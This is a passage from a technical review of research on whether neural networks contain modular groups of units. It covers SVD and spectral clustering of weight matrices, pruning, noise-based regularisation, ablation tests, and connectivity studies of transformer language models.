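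In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) repeated this kind of training on larger sets of photographs. They measured how much information about an image's class one gets from knowing which of four groups is most active. The maximum is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they found 0.049 nats with separated groups and 0.036 with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 they found 0.139 and 0.114. The difference between the two kinds of training is about as large as the variation between runs on ImageNet-100, and smaller than that variation on CIFAR-100.

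The results of their ablation test are less negative. They assigned each class to the group that responded to it most often, then switched the groups off one at a time. In one layer of the separated network, switching off a group lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on the classes assigned to it and by 16 on the others. In the ordinary network, the drops were 32 and 22 points. Separation may therefore make the groups somewhat more specialised, although the classes were also distributed less evenly among the separated network's groups.

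Rossigneux and Haroun got much stronger specialisation by letting only the most active group respond to each image and training the network to use all groups about equally. On ImageNet-100, this raised the information to 0.649 nats and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point compared with ordinary training. The method doesn't constrain the weights between groups, so the result is further evidence that functional modules don't require structural ones.

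### Newer measurements on language models

Recent work has measured connections in much larger networks, though mostly between attention heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, examined seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each pair of components, Wang calculated how closely the directions that one writes to the residual stream match the directions that the other reads:

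C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the stream, and R is the matrix through which the later one reads from it. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the directions are random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream.

For 70% to 89% of the pairs of attention heads in each model, how closely the two heads matched differed from chance by more than two standard deviations, compared with about 5% at initialisation. Many pairs matched more closely than chance and many others less closely. Modular structure requires both, because connections must be strong within groups and weak between them. In the Pythia models, strong matches appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the weak ones appeared later.

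However, non-random pairs don't necessarily form groups. Wang selected the strongest connections in GPT-2 small and divided the heads into communities by modularity maximisation. Ten runs of the search gave modularities between 0.264 and 0.285, and the division that Wang describes in detail has five communities and a modularity of 0.283. Wang doesn't compare this value with that of a randomised graph, and it isn't high for a graph with 133 heads and 717 links, since the best division of a random graph of that size has a modularity of about 0.27 or 0.28 by standard approximations.

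Communities can be meaningful even when the modularity score is low. Disabling one community of 30 heads removed 95% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, while disabling random sets of heads typically removed less than 3%. The network's connections are clearly organised, but the modularity score gives little reason to think that the network divides into separate parts.

For single neurons, Wang's measure can be computed from the product W_out W_in, which was recommended earlier for layers that communicate through a residual stream. It is the absolute value of each entry after scaling every neuron's reading and writing vectors to length one. GPT-2 small has about 620 million eligible pairs of neurons, and most have values close to what chance predicts. But 140,927 pairs have a value of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14. The table therefore contains real connections, but they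 make up only about 0.02% of its entries. The leading factors of an SVD could easily reflect a few unusually well-connected neurons instead of large groups.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, looked for groups they knew existed. In Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, sets of four attention heads share some of their weights by design. The researchers compared heads by the strengths of their incoming connections. For the connections that affect what a head searches for, the average similarity was 0.981 within a set and 0.958 between sets. The difference is more than 30 standard deviations from what random sets would give, but heads in different sets are still almost as similar as heads in the same set.

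## Do groups found in the weights match what the network computes?

Networks that memorised random pixels had about as much group structure as some digit classifiers, so groups in the weights need not correspond to anything meaningful in the task. Researchers can check whether they do by training a network on a task whose parts are known in advance, or by removing parts of a trained network and seeing what it can no longer do.

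### Three networks merged into one

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, began with three small, separate networks with random weights. Each had 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs. They combined the inputs and outputs of all three into one dataset, then trained a new, undivided network with 45 hidden units to reproduce it, using an L1 penalty to push unneeded weights towards zero.

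The grouping method kept only the connections whose absolute weight passed a threshold, then grouped the units of each layer by which units in the neighbouring layers they connect to. Like the SVD approach, it ignores signs and puts units with the same partners together. It recovered all three original networks.

Watanabe and colleagues then made the problem harder by adding between one and ten bundles of connections to the networks that generated the data. Each bundle joined a randomly chosen group of units to a group in the next layer, for example the inputs of the first network to the hidden units of the second. The method still recovered the groups almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles, but failed with eight or more. They show these results in diagrams without a recovery score, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

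The method kept working for surprisingly long. The three original networks contain six bundles, so with seven more added between networks, 54% of the connection strength crosses between groups if all the bundles are equally strong. It would be 67% if every group connected equally to every other, so the n-cut would show very little modularity. Grouping by partners still works because the groups differ in which partners they have, and it fails once two groups in the same layer have nearly the same ones. The same should be true of SVD of |W|, so recovering the right groups doesn't show that the groups work independently.

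Watanabe and colleagues also trained 300 networks on the data from three independent parts. Networks with clearer groups made smaller errors on new data, with a correlation of −0.58 for one choice of penalty and threshold. The correlation disappeared when the inputs depended strongly on one another, and it was close to zero (−0.03) for networks trained on real statistics about Japanese municipalities. Clear groups were therefore a sign of good learning only when the task had separate parts.

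### Boolean tasks with a known hierarchy

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. They built each function from smaller sub-functions, so they knew the hierarchy a method should find.

The first experiment tested whether ordinary training produces weights that reflect the structure of the task. In one function, two of the four outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two depend only on the last two. For each input and output, multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products gives a measure of how strongly they are connected. If the weights reflect the task, this sum should be much smaller when the output doesn't depend on the input than when it does.

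All nine networks learned the function perfectly. The three with one hidden layer passed this test, but the six with two or three hidden layers failed it.

Cancellation could explain how a network gets every answer right without passing. Suppose an irrelevant input reaches an output through two hidden units, with weight products of 0.5 and −0.5. While both units are active, the input has no effect on the output, but the absolute values of the products sum to 1. A method that uses only the sizes of the weights cannot detect that the two halves of the task are independent in such a network.

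Patil and colleagues got better results by repeatedly pruning and retraining the network for as long as accuracy held up. Removing the smallest weights separated the unrelated inputs and outputs, but it wasn't enough for a second function, in which three intermediate values depend on all the inputs and many outputs depend on them. The pruned networks spread these values over more than three units.

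Their explanation is that the first rounds of pruning remove some connections from every unit, so no unit keeps enough connections to compute a value that depends on all the inputs. They therefore removed whole units first, starting with those whose activity affected the error least, and removed single connections only when they could remove no more units. The resulting networks passed both tests.

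To find modules in a pruned network, they grouped the units in each layer by which later units they can reach, then merged groups in adjacent layers that connect mainly to each other. They ran 36 trials per function, with three widths, three depths and four random starting points. They report the success rates for Boolean functions mainly as charts, and the trends are:

- Success was high when the network had more layers than the function's hierarchy needed. Shallower networks merged some of the sub-functions.
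- Success rose with the number of outputs that used a sub-function.
- Success fell as two sub-functions came to share more of their inputs.

Some trials may have been wrongly counted as failures, because several hierarchies can compute the same Boolean function. Many of the unsuccessful trials found one of the alternatives, usually a less efficient one.

The clearest result comes from Patil and colleagues, who trained networks to name two handwritten digits side by side. In 33 of 36 trials, the network ended up with two completely separate modules. The separation was much cleaner than in the half-image experiments of Filan and colleagues, whose pruning didn't remove whole units or continue until accuracy suffered. But naming two digits is an easy case because the inputs and outputs are already separate. On a task that combines the two digits in later computations, Patil and colleagues' method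 rarely sorted the middle layers correctly.

### Does a modular task produce modular weights?

Pruning forces a network to use fewer weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete) investigates a different pressure, and its method for finding modules is unusually close to SVD of |W|.

Their task consists of four unrelated functions. The network receives four numbers and has to apply a different nonlinear function to each. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and nothing in its design separates the four numbers. To count the modules in a layer, they:

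1. take each unit's incoming weights, scale them to length one and drop the signs;
2. compute the similarity S between every two units, by multiplying matching weights and adding up the products;
3. divide each row of S by its total and subtract the result from the identity matrix;
4. sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and find the biggest gap between neighbours.

If the biggest gap comes after the fourth eigenvalue, there are four modules. The eigenvectors of S are singular vectors of the rescaled |W|, so apart from the division in step 3, the method is SVD of |W| with a rule for counting groups.

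For the earlier table of two equal groups, with strengths of 0.9 inside and 0.1 across, the eigenvalues for the later units are 0, 0.36, 1 and 1. The biggest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the rule gives two groups. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.96, 1 and 1. The biggest gap now comes after the first, so the rule gives one group. Unlike k-means, this rule can show that the units don't divide into groups.

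It is also strict, counting two equal groups as two modules only if less than about 15% of the connection strength crosses between them. For four equal groups, the limit is about 22%. The weak groups that Filan and colleagues found in ordinary networks would not count as modules.

| Pressure during training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | No modules |
| Noise of constant size | No modules |
| L2 penalty | No modules |
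| L1 penalty | Very few connections, no stable count |
| Noise that grows with a unit's activity | Four modules |
| Penalty on squared weight times squared activity | Four modules |
| Dropout of 5% of units | Modular |

Even a task with four independent parts didn't produce modular weights by itself. A network can solve the task in far more ways by mixing the four numbers in the early layers and unmixing them later than by keeping them apart, and ordinary training doesn't favor separation.

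The mathematics shows why only some kinds of noise help. Suppose that a unit with activity h receives random noise with variance σ²|h|^α. The noise reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights W, and the squared error it adds there is, on average,

σ² Σ W² |h|^α

where the sum is over all the connections between the two layers. If α = 0, the noise has a constant size and the activity drops out. What remains is an L2 penalty, which has the same value whether or not a unit mixes signals. If α is 1 or 2, active units are noisier. Two units whose effects cancel are then expensive, because their signals cancel but their noise doesn't. A network can avoid this cost by not letting irrelevant signals through in the first place.

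Dropout belongs in the second category. Switching a unit off with probability p is like adding noise whose variance is about ph². This may explain the surprising effect of dropout on Filan and colleagues' pruned networks.

The modules also changed with the task. When the network had to mix two of the four numbers before applying the functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the mixing came last, every layer had four modules except the final one, which combined two of the outputs.

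Most of these results are examples from individual networks. Qian and colleagues report five runs for one experiment, in which stronger noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors. The amount of data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent functions, so it isn't obvious that the same pressure would produce modules in a photograph classifier.

### Five rules and a penalty on weights

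Shi and colleagues trained one network on five arithmetic rules and looked for modules made of weights instead of units. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units, and the rules share the same inputs but have separate outputs. For every weight, the researchers measured or estimated how much each rule's output would change if that weight were zero. For each rule, they then selected the quarter of the weights in each table that had the largest effects, leaving out any with negligible effects.

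If pᵣ is the share of a selected weight's importance that belongs to rule r, its score is

(Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

which is 0 if the weight serves all five rules equally and 1 if it serves only one. The modularity of a table is the average of these scores, with important weights counting for more. Across 30 networks without a penalty, the medians for the first two of the three tables that lead into hidden layers were 0.278 and 0.375, similar to the low score of the third. The strong L1 penalty that made the third table so specialized had much less effect on the first, where the rules continued to share weights. An L2 penalty produced less specialization in the deeper tables than an L1 penalty did.

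Shi and colleagues don't report a baseline from random selections, which makes these scores hard to interpret. If the five rules' selections were unrelated and all the selected weights mattered equally, the score would be about 0.51. Networks without a penalty scored well below this, so their rules shared important weights more than they would by chance. With a strong penalty, far fewer weights have any effect, and the smallest selection covered only about 1% of them. Unrelated selections of that size would hardly overlap, so they would score about 0.98. Much of the rise in modularity could therefore come from the selections getting smaller.

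A second test kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the rest to zero. With a strong penalty, accuracy on that rule stayed close to the full network's, while accuracy on the other rules fell. The fall was partly inevitable, because the selection leaves out the weights that lead to the other rules' outputs.

The most convincing evidence comes from combining subnetworks. One of the five rules is a(a + b), which Shi and colleagues computed by feeding the addition subnetwork's result into the multiplication subnetwork, with no further training. With strong penalties, this matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the rule, so the selected weights can add and multiply outside their original setting. The method also worked to some extent in networks without a penalty, though the subnetworks were much larger. In this case, the penalty seems to make existing functional modules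 more compact rather than create them.

### Removing groups of units

The groups in these experiments come from artificial tasks or from training designed to encourage them. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested groups in image classifiers with no such pressure beyond standard methods like dropout. They applied spectral clustering to a graph of absolute weights, then split each cluster by layer, so that every group contained units from one layer only. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, in two respects:

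- *Importance* is the loss of accuracy when the group is switched off.
- *Coherence* is how far the units in a group respond to the same thing. One measure is whether switching the group off damages some classes much more than others. Another uses an image that the researchers optimise to drive the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can drive all the units strongly, they probably detect related features.

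Two statistics summarise the comparisons. The *Fisher statistic* is the average of −ln p, where p is a group's rank among the random groups, expressed as a fraction. The most important or coherent groups have small p. The Fisher statistic would be 0.98 by chance, and a few outstanding groups can raise it a lot even if the others are ordinary. The *effect measure* describes the typical group and is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's result and μ is the average for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference.

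| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class differences, effect | Image response, Fisher | Image response, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |

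Every network had more highly important groups than expected by chance, but the typical group was more important than a random one in only two of the five networks. The effect of 1.21 in VGG-16 corresponds to about 50% more damage than a random group causes, and the effect of 0.68 in the CIFAR-10 network corresponds to about half as much damage as a random group causes.

The results for coherence depend on the measure. Switching off a typical group affected the classes *more* evenly than switching off a random group. The groups may still consist of units that detect similar features, since features such as colours and curves are useful for recognising many classes. The optimised images test this more directly, and on that test the groups in the ImageNet networks did slightly better than random groups.

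Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately, using only its connections to neighbouring layers, which is closer to the SVD method. The Fisher statistic for image response was then 1.90 for VGG-16 and 2.23 for the similar VGG-19. For the two smaller convolutional networks it was 1.00 and 1.02, about what chance would give.

There was no clear overall difference between the results of clustering by weights and clustering by how similarly the units respond to images, which is encouraging for a method that never runs the network. The CIFAR-10 network was a large exception. Clustering each of its layers by responses raised the Fisher statistic for image response from 1.00 to 2.67.

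The random groups match the real ones in number of units but not in the size of their weights, which is a problem for the whole comparison. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that the sum of a channel's absolute weights is one of the best signals of its importance. If clustering tends to put units with large weights together, some groups will look important simply because of those weights. The image measure has the same weakness, since it adds up the sizes of the units' responses, and units with large incoming weights have large responses.

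### Are units only wires?

Csordás and colleagues have a more basic objection to grouping units. They argue that when two functions share units but not weights, the units are "mere 'wires' for transmitting information", and grouping them can't reveal the modules.

Suppose a network performs two tasks at different times, and every hidden unit takes part in both but receives its input for each task through different weights. If all the weights have the same magnitude, every hidden unit has the same column in |W|, so neither SVD nor any other method based on |W| could divide the hidden units into groups, even though each task has its own incoming weights.

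Their alternative is to train a mask over individual weights. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. The researchers repeatedly sample which weights to keep, run the otherwise frozen network on one task, and adjust the chances to reduce the error. A penalty lowers the chance of keeping weights that the task doesn't need. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose chance is above one half. It can only keep or remove weights, because rescaling them might change what the network computes.

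In the network that adds or multiplies, an extra input selects the operation. The two operations have the same input and output units, which should favor shared weights. They shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the addition weights were kept, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers even when the extra input selected multiplication.

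Similar operations didn't lead to shared weights, as the two separate adders already suggested. Another experiment used a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The tasks could have shared all their later layers, but they shared little until the network ran out of unused weights.

A network may contain several copies of one function in different places, so units that do the same kind of work may have different connections.

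Csordás and colleagues also found modules for single classes in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, without masking the weights into the final output. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but changed little on the others. For example, without the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds.

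Hod and colleagues' groups of units were less class-specific than random groups, but this supports the objection less strongly than it seems to, because comparing the groups with trained masks isn't quite fair. A mask trained without aeroplanes is designed to discard whatever the network uses only for aeroplanes, while clustering receives no information about classes.

The best reply is that the objection applies more to tasks than to features. A colour detector is still a colour detector if a hundred classes use it, and the claim in *Branch Specialization* is about which kinds of features connect to one another. Grouping units is reasonable for that claim, as long as each unit has one main meaning. Hod and colleagues' results add some empirical support. Their groups, based on weights alone, were more important and more coherent than random groups, which shouldn't happen if units were interchangeable.

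This reply only partly succeeds. It doesn't help with units that represent several features, and the evidence for it is modest and doesn't control for strength. The objection also implies that failing to find groups of units doesn't show that a network has no modules, and the reply doesn't address this. The objection is a better reason to distrust negative results from SVD of |W| than positive ones.

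### A direct test of an SVD grouping

A direct test would remove one group found by SVD, measure which abilities fail, and compare the damage with that from random groups of equal size and strength. For the first two layers of InceptionV1, it could work like this:

1. Decompose |W| and divide the first layer's units into two groups without looking at what they respond to.
2. Choose two abilities that the groups might support, such as judging the average colour of a simple pattern and judging the angle of its edges. Li and Deza used tasks like these to test branches. Train a simple readout for each ability on a later layer of the intact network, and then freeze it.
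3. Remove the first group by fixing each of its units at its average activity, and measure how much accuracy each readout loses. Restore the group and do the same with the second.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random divisions in which the groups have the same sizes and nearly the same total strengths, counting both incoming and outgoing weights.

The result to look for is a *double dissociation*, where removing one group mainly damages colour and removing the other mainly damages edges. If C₁ and E₁ are the losses in colour and edge accuracy from removing the first group, and C₂ and E₂ those from removing the second, a suitable score is

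(C₁ − E₁) − (C₂ − E₂)

For example, if the losses on the two abilities are 40 and 10 percentage points for the first group and 15 and 35 for the second, the score is (40 − 10) + (35 − 15) = 50. If the first group were more important in general and both its losses were 10 points larger, the score would still be 50. The sign depends only on which group comes first, so the comparison with random divisions should use the score's absolute value.

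The test also needs many more than 19 random divisions. Hod and colleagues used 19 random groups in each comparison, so their p-values couldn't be lower than 1/20.

Matching for strength may be impossible. If the leading factor only separates strong units from weak ones, one group will contain nearly all the strong units, and no random group of the same size will be as strong. The test then can't distinguish function from strength. Failure to find a match would be evidence that the groups reflect strength, and the remedy would be to decompose the normalised table instead of |W|.

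Even a high score might only confirm that the first group consists of colour detectors, since removing those is bound to damage colour vision. *Branch Specialization* also hypothesises that the two groups interact little. To test this, one could leave every unit in place and set only the weights between matching groups to zero. If the groups are nearly separate subgraphs, this should damage both abilities much less than zeroing random weights with the same total magnitude. This test also partly answers the objection about wires, because it removes weights instead of units.

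No published study appears to have done either test on groups from SVD of |W|. Golechha and colleagues switched off groups one at a time, but mainly to study networks they had trained to have separate groups. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) removed small groups of units from trained networks, choosing them by a score based on the spectrum of a graph of the units. Removing units with high scores lowered accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more on average than removing units with low scores, a small but highly significant difference (p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹³). But the study ranked units by importance instead of grouping them by their partners, and it measured overall accuracy, not which abilities failed.
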